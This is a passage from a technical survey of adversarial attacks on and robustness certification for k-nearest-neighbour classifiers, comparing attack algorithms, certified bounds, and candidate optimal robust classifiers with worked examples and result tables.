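| Diabetes (8) | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.078 |
| Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6 (25) | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.187 | 0.029 | 0.129 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.051 |
| Fashion-MNIST 3 v 5 (25) | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.075 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.094 |
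| Fourclass (2) | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.096 |
| Halfmoon (2) | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.096 |
| MNIST 1 v 7 (25) | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.070 | 0.221 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.097 |

Against both 1-NN and 3-NN, the direct attack was stronger than the black-box and kernel attacks on every data set except Australian credit. Extra computation did not produce a stronger attack here. Against 1-NN, the direct attack still needed 1.2 to 2.9 times the exact distance. The ratio was lowest on the two data sets with two features, where there are few wrong directions for a straight line to take.

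The approximate region-based attack came within 0.003 of the exact distance on all nine data sets for 1-NN. For 3-NN it was the strongest attack on every data set, but there was no exact result to compare it with. Its accuracy for 1-NN does not show that it is accurate for 3-NN, because the closest 1-NN region with another label always contains an opposite-label example, while the closest 3-NN region may not, as the five examples on a line show.

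### Gradient descent on the distances to neighbours

Sitawarin and Wagner attack the vote itself, by pulling the input towards a few wrong-label examples and pushing it away from a few with the right label. Their method, an improvement on one they had published in 2019, minimises

Σᵢ max{wᵢ (‖gᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + λ‖δ‖².

The gᵢ are m stored examples called guide samples, and η is the distance from the changed input to its k-th nearest neighbour. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a guide with a wrong label and −1 for a guide with the right label. A wrong-label guide adds to the sum until its distance from the changed input is less than η, and a right-label guide adds to it until that distance is greater than η. The small constant Δ prevents ties, and the last term keeps the change small.

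The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose half of the guides from one wrong class, taking the class whose nearest members are closest to the input, and the other half from the nearest examples with the right label.
2. Take gradient steps on δ. After every 20 steps, choose the guides again and recompute η.
3. Regularly classify the changed input with the real k-NN, and keep the shortest change that succeeds.
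4. Repeat with different values of λ, which a binary search selects, and from different starting points: the input itself and the three nearest wrong-label examples.

The 2019 version kept η and the guides fixed, and a fixed η can require a larger move than necessary. In the worked example, the input's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, but at the best boundary point, (2, 0.75), the nearest neighbours are 2.02 away. If η stayed at 1, the term for (4, 1) would not vanish until the input was within 1 of that example, which takes a move of 3.12 instead of 2.136.

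Sitawarin and Wagner compared the attacks on handwritten 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. They kept all 784 pixels and measured changes in ℓ₂. The table gives the mean distance and approximate total running time for 100 images.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact region-based | 2.475 (30 hours) | – | – |
| Approximate region-based | 2.475 (2 hours) | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.247 (44 hours) |
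| Gradient, 2019 version | 3.434 (1 minute) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 3.976 (1 minute) |
| Gradient, 2020 version | 2.748 (5 minutes) | 2.967 (5 minutes) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

The new attack's main advantage is speed. It took minutes, while the region-based attack took many hours. Its changes were also shorter, but only by less than 1% for k = 3 and about 5% for k = 5. It is faster partly because it can use a graphics processor. The region-based attack also slows down as k grows, because each program has more inequalities.

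For k = 1, the gradient attack's changes were 11% longer than necessary. There is little reason to accept that error, because the 30 hours were the result of using a general-purpose solver, and the dual solver of Wang, Liu and colleagues is far faster.

Sitawarin and Wagner considered only ℓ₂ changes for the gradient attack, because gradient methods generally do poorly at finding the smallest ℓ∞ change. With more than two classes, running the attack once for every wrong class gives a stronger result but takes proportionately longer. Unlike the region-based attack, the gradient attack also works when k-NN uses features computed by a neural network, as discussed in a later section.

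### Searching outwards through order-k cells

A failed gradient attack does not show how far away the boundary is. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, designed a search that can. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, starts in the order-k cell that contains the input and works outwards:

1. Compute the distance from the input to every wall of the current cell, and put the walls in a queue with the closest first.
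2. Take the closest wall from the queue. If the prediction changes on the other side, stop and return the distance to this wall.
3. Otherwise enter the cell on the other side, unless the search has already visited it, and add its walls to the queue.
4. Return to step 2.

For the five examples on a line, the search starts in the cell of the examples at 0, 4 and 5. This cell's only wall is at 6 and the prediction beyond it is blue, so the search stops immediately and returns the correct distance of 4, while the approximate region-based attack finds nothing.

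The answer is optimal if the search runs to the end. A straight line from the input to the closest differently labelled point crosses a series of walls, none of them further from the input than that point. The search takes walls in order of distance, so it follows this route before it accepts any longer one.

Because of the same ordering, the search can still bound the robustness radius if it runs out of time. Suppose the last wall the search took from the queue is 0.8 from the input, and the shortest successful change so far has length 1.1. Every wall closer than 0.8 has left the queue without leading to a different prediction, so the robustness radius lies between 0.8 and 1.1. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, no earlier attack on k-NN gave both a lower and an upper bound.

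The hard part is finding which of the k(n − k) candidates are walls. Two neighbouring order-k cells differ in exactly one of their k examples, and Sitawarin and colleagues proved that the incoming example must be a neighbour, in the ordinary 1-NN Voronoi diagram, of at least one of the k current examples. This shortens the list of candidates considerably in low dimensions, but in high dimensions an example may have very many Voronoi neighbours, and finding them takes a lot of computation.

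To handle larger data sets, the algorithm considers only the m stored examples closest to each of the k current nearest neighbours, so a cell has at most k²m candidate walls. With m = 20, k = 3 and 10,000 stored examples, this reduces the number of candidates from about 30,000 to at most 180. The approximation can miss a wall, and the search then no longer guarantees an optimal result or a valid lower bound. The upper bound remains valid because the algorithm checks walls that lead to a different prediction against the full set of bisectors.

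The search also first runs the 2020 gradient attack, then ignores every wall further away than the size of the change that the attack found. This reduced the total running time by 2% to 75%, depending on the data.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared the approximate search with three other attacks on seven data sets, using 100 test points and repeating each experiment ten times with different training and test data. One of the rivals was a heuristic for larger k by Wang, Liu and colleagues, which also solves programs for a selection of regions. These are the mean ℓ₂ distances for k = 3:

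| Data set | Gradient, 2020 version | Approximate region-based | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Outward search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.447 | 0.365 |
| Covtype | 0.193 | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.145 |
| Diabetes | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.079 |
| Fourclass | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| Gaussian (artificial) | 0.044 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| Letters | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
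| Fashion-MNIST 0 v 6 | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.151 |

The outward search has the lowest mean on all seven data sets, but its advantage over the gradient attack is clear only on the first three. On the other four, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its average improvement over the best rival falls from 11% for k = 3 to 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. At k = 7, the gradient attack has the lower mean on three data sets. The outward search starts from a result of the gradient attack and can only shorten the perturbation, so the gradient attack's lower means probably come from differences between runs or settings.

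It does best where the classes overlap, because small regions with the wrong label lie close to the input there and the other attacks tend to miss them. On artificial data from two overlapping normal distributions, with k = 7, the region-based attack needed about five times the distance. Such data are an unusual test of robustness, since k-NN labels only about two thirds of them correctly even without an attacker.

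The drawback is that the search is slow. With a limit of 100 seconds per test point, it took from 12 minutes (Covtype) to 107 minutes (Fashion-MNIST) for 100 points. On the Australian credit data it took 56 minutes, compared with 8 seconds for the region-based attack. The published times are identical for k = 3, 5 and 7, so they do not show how running time grows with k.

Sitawarin and colleagues varied the time allowed for the attacks on three data sets. With about a second per point, at least one other attack was both faster and stronger than the outward search on two of the data sets. With more time, the other attacks hardly improved, and the outward search was 10% to 20% better than the best of them.

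### Recent solvers from research on explanations

Most recent work on finding the smallest successful change comes from research on counterfactual explanations. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (2023) reports large reductions in the time needed to find the exact answer. *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) solves an optimisation problem for classifiers with two labels. Barceló and colleagues describe that method as very similar to their own for Euclidean distance, so it does not remove the obstacle to exact attacks for large k.

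De Leone and Magagnini (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data*, extend the problem to uncertain records. Each record and the counterfactual are convex sets of possible values instead of single points. They search for a solution with a heuristic, so the result is again approximate.

### How a weak attack makes a classifier look robust

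Every approximate attack overestimates the robustness radius, so a large estimate may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack is poor. On MNIST 1 v 7, the direct attack gives an average radius of 0.161 for 1-NN, more than twice the true average of 0.070.

The error can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked an ordinary 5-NN classifier that stored the full MNIST training set. Under their 2019 attack, its mean ℓ₂ distance was 3.32. A neural network trained on adversarial examples, which they tested with a standard attack for networks, had a mean distance of 2.83, so 5-NN appeared more robust. Their 2020 attack reduced the 5-NN mean to 2.19, below the network's mean.

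Comparisons between values of k are especially prone to error because approximate attacks tend to get worse as k grows. In the experiment on 3s and 5s, the mean distance rose by 31% between k = 1 and k = 5 under the approximate region-based attack, but by 13% under the 2020 gradient attack. The exact distance for k = 1 was 2.475 and the best attack's distance for k = 5 was 3.091, so the true increase was at most 25%. Some of the apparent robustness at k = 5 under the region-based attack was therefore due to the attack missing shorter changes.

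Running several attacks on each input and keeping the shortest successful change reduces the error, because the result is still an upper bound, at least as tight as any single attack's. *Adversarial Frontiers* evaluates neural networks with such combinations. This helps with k-NN because the attacks fail in different ways. The region-based attack misses regions that contain no stored example, while gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

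## Proving that no small perturbation changes the prediction

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size alters the prediction for an input. A failed attack does not prove this, because an untested change could still alter the prediction. Certificates often take the form of a lower bound on the robustness radius.

A certification method is sound if it certifies only robust inputs, and complete if it certifies all of them. An incomplete method is still useful, though it leaves some inputs undecided, but an unsound one can't serve as proof. On a test set, the share of inputs with correct and certified predictions is a lower bound on astuteness, and the share still classified correctly under the best known attack is an upper bound.

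Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional neural network on MNIST, letting the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. An attack made the network wrong on 81.68% of test images, and a leading verification method for networks could not certify any of the rest, so the network's astuteness was somewhere between 0% and 18.32%. For 1-NN, the upper and lower bounds were both 72.94%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the network's astuteness was between 0% and 18.15%, and 1-NN's was 21.75%. The network was more accurate without an attacker, and Wang and colleagues don't recommend 1-NN in general, because it makes too many errors on harder images even when they haven't been altered.

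### The distance to a bisecting plane

The exact computation for 1-NN already gives the best possible certificate. A much simpler calculation gives a slightly weaker one, using the distances to bisecting planes that let the exact solver skip most of its programs. For an input x that the classifier labels red, the distance to the plane between a red example u and a blue example v is

c(u, v) = max(‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖², 0) / (2‖v − u‖).

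To make v the nearest example of all, the input must cross the plane between v and every red example, so it must travel at least as far as the most distant of these planes. The attacker can choose any blue example, which gives the bound of Wang and colleagues:

robustness radius ≥ min over blue v of ( max over red u of c(u, v) ).

In the worked example, the two planes are 2 and 2.080 from the input, so the bound is 2.080. The true radius is slightly larger, at 2.136, because the attacker has to reach the corner where the planes meet, while the bound is calculated from the distance to each plane separately.

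The same argument works for other attackers if the last factor in the denominator changes. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every coordinate at once, so the distance to a plane has ‖v − u‖₁ in place of the Euclidean length. An ℓ₁ attacker does best by changing a single coordinate, so the factor becomes ‖v − u‖∞.

| Attacker's norm | Bound from bisecting planes | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 2.080 | 2.136 |
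| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ₁ | 2.5 | 2.5 |

### From one plane to several

A verifier can close the gap in ℓ₂ by combining planes. Write s(u) for half the difference ‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖². Every change δ that makes v the nearest example satisfies δ · (v − u) ≥ s(u) for each red u. Now choose any multipliers λ(u) ≥ 0 and let w = Σ λ(u)(v − u). Multiplying the inequalities by the multipliers and adding them gives δ · w ≥ Σ λ(u)s(u). Since δ · w is never more than half of ‖δ‖² + ‖w‖², it follows that

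‖δ‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ(u)s(u) − ‖w‖².

Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid lower bound. In the worked example, s is 8 for (0, 1) and 7.5 for (1, −1). Using only the second multiplier, at its best value of 0.577, reproduces the bound of 2.080. Multipliers of 0.1 and 0.45 raise it to 2.116, and the optimal pair, 0.219 and 0.375, gives the exact radius.

The dual solver of Wang and colleagues adjusts these multipliers, so a verifier can stop the solver early and still have a proof. Unlike an attacker, who needs only one blue example that works, a verifier needs a bound for every blue example, since a shorter change might reach one that was left out.

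On MNIST, the simple bound averaged 1.370 over 100 test images, 8% below the exact mean of 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST it averaged 1.073, 5% below the exact mean of 1.128. The bound took 102 seconds for the 100 MNIST images. The exact computation took only 178 seconds because its solver skips nearly all of its programs. Since the bound saves so little time, there is usually little reason to use it instead of the exact value for 1-NN.

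### Extending the bound to larger k

An exact answer takes far more computation for larger k, so the bound becomes more useful. Suppose there are two labels, red and blue, and k is odd, and let m = (k + 1)/2 be the number of votes needed for a majority. To change a prediction from red to blue, the attacker must perturb the input so that at least m of its k nearest examples are blue, leaving at most m − 1 red.

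Each of those m blue examples must then be closer to the changed input than all but m − 1 of the red examples. For each blue example v, the attacker can leave the m − 1 most distant planes uncrossed but must reach the next most distant, so the change must be at least as long as D(v), the m-th largest value of c(u, v) over the red examples u. The attacker needs m blue examples, so the change must be at least as long as the m-th smallest D(v).

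The five examples on a line from the previous section show the calculation. The red examples are at 0, 5 and 14, the blue ones at 4 and 12, and the input is at 2. For k = 3, m is 2.

- For the blue example at 4, none of the three dividing points lies ahead of the input, so D is 0.
- For the blue example at 12, the distances to the dividing points are 4, 6.5 and 0. The second largest is 4, so D is 4.

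The second smallest D is 4, which is exactly the robustness radius.

Computing the bound takes about the same time for any k, but Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the bound and their best attack widens quickly as k grows. They measured both on 100 correctly classified images of handwritten 0s and 8s. The first two columns of figures are mean ℓ₂ distances.

| k | Lower bound | Best attack | Attack divided by bound |
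|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

They call these bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but an overstatement for k = 9. The mean radius for 9-NN could be anywhere from 2.18 to 3.79, so the figures don't show whether 9-NN is more robust than 1-NN. Some of the gap comes from the attack, which is approximate. The rest comes from the bound, which allows a different set of m − 1 red examples to be ignored for each blue one and doesn't require a single point to satisfy all the conditions.

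With more than two labels, a verifier can keep the predicted label and merge all the others into one. The bound stays valid because the predicted label cannot lose while it holds a majority of the k votes. The bound may be lower than necessary, because it also treats the prediction as changed when the wrong labels together hold a majority but none of them alone beats the predicted label.

### Certifying with intervals and zonotopes

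Abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis for proving that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. It runs the program on a set of values instead of a single value, and at each step keeps a simple shape that contains every possible result. In *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024) apply it to k-NN. They start from the region of inputs the attacker can reach, bound the distances from that region to the stored examples, and run a version of the vote that uses these bounds.

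The simplest shape is an interval for each number. If an ℓ∞ attacker can change each coordinate in the worked example by up to 1, both coordinates lie in [−1, 1]. The squared distance to the positive example at (0, 1) lies in [0, 5], and the squared distance to the negative example at (4, 1) lies in [9, 29]. The first interval lies entirely below the second, so the positive example is closer wherever the attacker moves the input, which certifies the prediction.

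Interval arithmetic can prove that the prediction holds only for changes up to about 1.32, although the true ℓ∞ radius is 2. Both examples have the same second coordinate, so moving the input up or down changes the two squared distances by the same amount and cannot affect which is smaller. Interval arithmetic bounds each distance separately, so it compares the largest possible distance to one example with the smallest possible distance to the other, even though no single input produces both.

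Zonotopes preserve part of the dependence between distances. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of a few unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Two distances that depend on the same coordinate share its unknown, so comparing them cancels their common terms. Squaring is not linear, so the usual rule replaces the nonlinear part of each square with a new, independent unknown, which loses some accuracy. With this rule, a zonotope calculation certifies the worked example for perturbations up to about 1.46.

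Neither shape does as well here as the plane-distance bound, which gives 2. That bound subtracts the two squared distances before computing extreme values, so the squares cancel exactly. Abstract interpretation is more flexible, because it can handle many kinds of region and follows the classifier's own steps. Fassina and colleagues also use it to certify individual fairness, meaning that similar individuals receive the same prediction.

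The open-source tool kNAVe works in this way. According to its documentation, abstract-machine-learning's *Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, it returns a set containing every label that occurs in the region, and possibly others. A set with only one label proves that the prediction cannot change within the region, while a larger set may mean that an attack exists or only that the shapes were too coarse. In a thesis on the approach, Fassina reports high percentages of provably robust predictions on most of the reference data sets. Such percentages depend on the size of the permitted change, since every method certifies more predictions when the region is smaller.

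### Exact certificates for larger k

Inputs that are robust but uncertified are a problem in practice because users cannot distinguish them from vulnerable ones. In *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) present a sound and complete method, which leaves no robust input uncertified. It divides the space into hypercubes and analyses what they call an adversarial proximity precedence graph.

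An example shows why dividing the region helps. Let the input be (0, 0), with positive examples at (−2, 1) and (2, 1) and a negative one at (0, 3). An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.9 cannot change the 1-NN prediction. Yet comparing the examples two at a time over the whole square does not prove this, because the negative example is closer than the left positive one in the top right corner and closer than the right positive one in the top left corner. For the same reason, the plane-distance bound is 0.5, half the true ℓ∞ radius of 1.

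Cutting the square down the middle solves the problem. The left positive example is closer than the negative one throughout the left half, and the right positive example is closer throughout the right half. This certifies both halves, and therefore the whole square.

The graph extends this reasoning from the nearest example to the k nearest:

1. The nodes are stored examples, and directed edges record their relative proximity to the region the attacker can reach.
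2. The certifier follows paths of k examples through the graph. Each path is a candidate list of the k nearest neighbours of some changed input.
3. It checks the proximity conditions along each path and records the path's majority label.
4. If only one label appears, no permitted change alters the prediction. If several appear, the prediction is not robust.

The conclusion in the last step is valid only if all the conditions on a path can hold at the same point. In the example above, the square contains points where the negative example is closer than one positive example and points where it is closer than the other, but no point where it is closer than both. A method that accepted the negative example as a possible nearest neighbour would report an attack that doesn't exist.

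Certifying a prediction against changes up to a fixed size is easier than finding the exact radius. If k stored examples are closer than another example to every point in the region, the other example can never vote, so the certifier can ignore it. A small region therefore leaves few candidates. More combinations become possible as the region or k grows, and given the known hardness results for large k, there is no reason to expect a complete method to be fast on every data set.

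Ranzato and colleagues report that their method is scalable and has significantly higher certification rates than existing techniques on widely used data sets. Because the method is complete, the additional inputs it certifies are robust ones that earlier sound methods missed, and no later method can certify a larger share of the same inputs against the same changes. Further progress on those inputs has to come from a faster method or a more robust classifier.

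### Training a classifier for a larger certificate

A nearest-prototype classifier gives an input the label of its closest prototype. Prototypes work like the stored examples in 1-NN, but training can choose their positions to increase the certified radius. A few hundred prototypes can replace tens of thousands of stored images, so certification takes much less computation.

The oldest certificate for these classifiers uses only the triangle inequality. Perturbing an input by r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r. If the nearest prototype with the predicted label is at distance a and the nearest with another label is at distance b, the prediction cannot change when r is less than (b − a)/2. This holds for any metric, as long as the perturbation is measured in the same metric.

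In the worked example, half the difference in distances gives a bound of (4.123 − 1)/2 = 1.56, well below the 2.080 from bisecting planes. Under Euclidean distance, the bound from bisecting planes is always at least as large as the other. For one pair of prototypes, c(u, v) equals half the difference in distances multiplied by (‖x − v‖ + ‖x − u‖)/‖v − u‖. This factor is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between the two prototypes.

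If the voting distance differs from the attacker's norm, the triangle inequality becomes much weaker. Changing each of 784 pixels by r can alter an ℓ₁ distance by as much as 784r, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ₁ figure divided by 784. Voráček and Hein (2022) studied all nine pairings of ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ as the voting distance and the attacker's norm:

| Voting distance | Attacker's norm | What they provide |
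|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ | Scalable algorithms for the exact radius |
| ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ | Improved lower bounds |

The exact algorithms all rely on the fact that nearest-neighbour voting under Euclidean distance has decision boundaries made of flat pieces. Voráček and Hein used their efficient lower bounds to train prototypes, and the resulting classifier had better ℓ₂ guarantees on MNIST than neural networks. The comparison is between provable guarantees, so some of the networks' disadvantage may come from looser certificates.

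Training can also leave the stored examples where they are and change how the classifier measures distance. A Mahalanobis distance weights and mixes the coordinates through a matrix M: the squared distance between a and b is (a − b)ᵀM(a − b), where M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The walls are still flat, but they tilt as M changes. For an attacker limited in ordinary ℓ₂, the distance from the input to the plane between u and v becomes

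max(d(x, v) − d(x, u), 0) / (2‖M(v − u)‖),

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying M by a constant changes nothing, so training cannot increase the bound merely by inflating all the distances.

Suppose the second coordinate in the worked example counts a quarter as much as the first. The plane between (4, 1) and (1, −1) becomes steeper, and its distance from the input increases from 2.080 to 2.466. This plane alone now determines the robustness radius, so the bound is exact. The radius has grown from 2.136 to 2.466 without any change to the stored examples.

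Metric learning aimed only at accuracy can reduce robustness. If two classes differ by 0.1 in one coordinate, putting all the weight on that coordinate may separate them perfectly, but the decision boundary is then at most 0.05 from at least one class. Robust metric learning uses the distance to the plane as its training objective. For each training example, the algorithm randomly draws a nearby example with the same label and a nearby one with a different label, computes the distance to the plane between them, and adjusts M by gradient steps to increase it. Because these random draws replace the minimum and maximum over all examples, the training objective is not itself a certificate. After training, the full bound for 1-NN or larger k still gives a proof for each input.

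### When the training data change instead

A different kind of certificate guarantees that a prediction survives tampering with the stored examples, while the input stays fixed. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the unmodified k-NN vote provides such guarantees, because each stored example has at most one vote. On MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, these guarantees were stronger than those of the best certified defences built for the purpose. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, ask whether removing up to n possibly poisoned examples could change the prediction. Their quick test takes the k + n nearest examples, removes n with the winning label, and checks that this label still wins. For k = 5 and n = 2, six red examples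 and one blue become four red and one blue, so the prediction stays red. Poisoned data can also affect which k the user selects, so the test must succeed with the same label for every candidate k. If the test fails, the method searches for a set of removals that changes the prediction. With n = 150 on CIFAR10, it settled every test case, while an earlier certifier settled 36% and the method of Jia and colleagues 10%. Those two methods can only certify robustness, so they leave every vulnerable prediction undecided.

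## What the best possible classifier under attack looks like

With enough data, a defence should approach some ideal classifier, and researchers have proposed several. Each assumes full knowledge of the data distribution, so it serves as a goal for defences rather than a usable method.

### Why the most accurate classifier is a poor target

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the obvious candidate, but it fails completely on the oscillating example mentioned earlier, from the 2020 paper by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The printed formula for the label probability, η(x) = 1/2 + sin(4πx/r), runs from −1/2 to 3/2, so it cannot be a probability. Halving the sine term repairs it:

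η(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 · sin(4πx/r).

For r = 0.1, η completes 20 oscillations. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts positive in the first half of each oscillation and negative in the second, and its accuracy is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 82%. Its label changes every 0.025, so an attacker who can move the input by 0.1 can always change the prediction. Its astuteness is therefore zero, which is worse than the one half that a constant classifier achieves.

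No classifier can achieve astuteness above one half here. A classifier that robustly assigns both labels must leave a gap of at least 2r between the inputs it robustly labels positive and those it robustly labels negative. Each gap lowers astuteness by r, and placing a region's edges well recovers at most 0.08r.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, explain that finding the best classifier is harder under attack because the error at x depends on the labels of all points within r of it. The labels therefore have to be chosen together, whereas without an attacker the best label for x depends only on η(x) and can be chosen separately for each point.

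### The r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues make that choice by considering only the inputs where a classifier is robust. For a classifier f, let Sⱼ be the set of inputs where f predicts j and has a robustness radius of at least r. The astuteness of f is the sum, over all labels j, of the probability that an example lies in Sⱼ and has true label j.

They therefore look for the sets S₁, S₂, … that maximise

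Σⱼ Pr(x is in Sⱼ and y = j),

subject to the condition that any two of the sets are at least 2r apart. The r-optimal classifier gives the label j to every point within r of the best Sⱼ. The proof that it has the highest possible astuteness takes three steps:

1. The robust sets of any classifier satisfy the distance condition. If a point of S₁ and a point of S₂ were less than 2r apart, their midpoint would be less than r from both, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.
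2. No classifier's astuteness can therefore exceed the maximum of the problem above.
3. The r-optimal classifier reaches this maximum. The best sets are 2r apart, so the surrounding zones of width r do not overlap, and the classifier is robust at every point of each set.

Sets exactly 2r apart are a borderline case because their zones touch. When r = 0, the distance condition disappears and the result is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Applying the same maximisation to a training set instead of a distribution gives adversarial pruning, which a later section covers.

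A one-dimensional example shows how the best decision boundary depends on r. Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x². The Bayes-optimal boundary is at √0.5 ≈ 0.707, where both labels are equally likely. With an attacker, moving a boundary b slightly to the right loses positive examples at b + r and gains negative ones at b − r. These balance at the best boundary, so (b + r)² = 1 − (b − r)², which gives b = √(0.5 − r²). For r = 0.1, the boundary moves only to 0.700, and astuteness is 69%. Once r exceeds about 0.118, the best classifier labels every input negative, with an astuteness of 67%.

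*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that the optimal boundary typically shifts only slightly when r is small. If the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth and the densities meet a non-degeneracy condition, the boundary of the robust optimum lies locally within a distance proportional to r of the Bayes-optimal one. The result does not cover the oscillating example, because r is four times the stripe width there.

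### Unequal gaps between classes

The r-optimal classifier needs one radius for the whole space, even if the classes are close together in one place and far apart in another. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the difficulty with four equally likely points:

- on the left, a positive point at (−1, 1.1) and a negative one at (−1, 0.9), which are 0.2 apart;
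- on the right, a positive point at (1, 2) and a negative one at (1, 0.9), which are 1.1 apart.

Differently labelled points on opposite sides are more than 2 apart. For r = 0.05, all four points can be robust, and the horizontal line x₂ = 1 is one r-optimal boundary. This line passes only 0.1 from the negative point on the right, although there is room for a distance of 0.55. For r = 0.5, the left pair is too close together, so the r-optimal classifier must mislabel one of those two points, which lowers its accuracy to 75%.

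### The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier

In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed a target without a fixed radius. Ordinary accuracy depends only on the support of the distribution, where data can occur, so the Bayes-optimal classifier can label all other points arbitrarily. Their neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier labels those points by nearest neighbour. Let μ⁺ be the points of the support where η is at least 1/2, and μ⁻ those where it is lower. The classifier predicts positive wherever μ⁺ is at least as close as μ⁻, and negative elsewhere. On the four points, it is the same as 1-NN.

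Chowdhury and Urner independently defined almost the same rule, the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. They assume that η equals 1/2 only on a set of probability zero, and they let ties go either way.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also replace the ball of radius r with a region that depends on the input. For a positive x, it contains every point that is closer to x than to any point of the support where η is 1/2 or less:

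V_x = {x′ : ‖x − x′‖ < distance from x′ to the points with η ≤ 1/2}.

The definition for a negative x is symmetrical, and the region of a point with η exactly 1/2 contains only that point. These regions need not be balls. In the four-point example, the region of (1, 2) extends upwards without limit, because moving up takes the input away from both negative points.

In their first theorem, they prove that the astuteness of this classifier equals the Bayes-optimal accuracy if the attacker must stay within V_x. Every point of V_x is closer to x than to the other class, so it gets the same label as x. Robustness then requires no loss of accuracy, but only because the permitted changes shrink wherever the classes are close. In the oscillating example, the support is the whole interval, so the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its astuteness at radius r is therefore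 still zero.

According to the second theorem, no equally accurate classifier can have robustness regions strictly larger than V_x at every x. As worded, this is false, because the regions can have any shape. In the four-point example, if each point's region is everything the classifier labels the same way as that point, the regions are strictly larger than V_x at all four points and accuracy is still 100%. The claim does hold for robustness radii when there is a closest pair of differently labelled points. If they are a distance D apart, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier gives both a radius of D/2, and no accurate classifier can give both a larger radius.

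Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe their classifier as a local maximum, since others can be more robust in some places. It can even be possible to increase the robustness at one point without reducing it at any other. For example, with positive points at 0 and 3 on a line and a negative point at 1, the classifier's boundaries are at 0.5 and 2, which gives the points at 0, 1 and 3 radii of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Moving the second boundary to 1.5 raises the radius at 3 to 1.5. The negative point keeps its radius of 0.5, because the first boundary already limits it.

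### The targets side by side

The table compares the targets on the four points. Where a definition leaves some labels open, the table uses one simple choice.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at 0.05 | Astuteness at 0.5 | Astuteness at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, with boundary x₂ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Neighbourhood-preserving (and margin-canonical) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
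| r-optimal for r = 0.5, by 1-NN without the left negative point | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| r-optimal for r = 0.9, always positive | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Highest possible | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

An r-optimal classifier is best at its own radius and may do poorly at others. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is fully accurate but loses astuteness at any radius larger than half the local gap. At radius 0.9, it is less astute than the line x₂ = 1, which gives the positive point on the right a radius of 1 by reducing the negative point's radius.

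The r-optimal classifier for r = 0.9 is also not unique. Another one labels points within 0.9 of (1, 0.9) negative and all other points positive. Its astuteness at 0.9 is also 50%, but its accuracy is 75%. Choosing the most accurate of the r-optimal classifiers would therefore be a sensible refinement.

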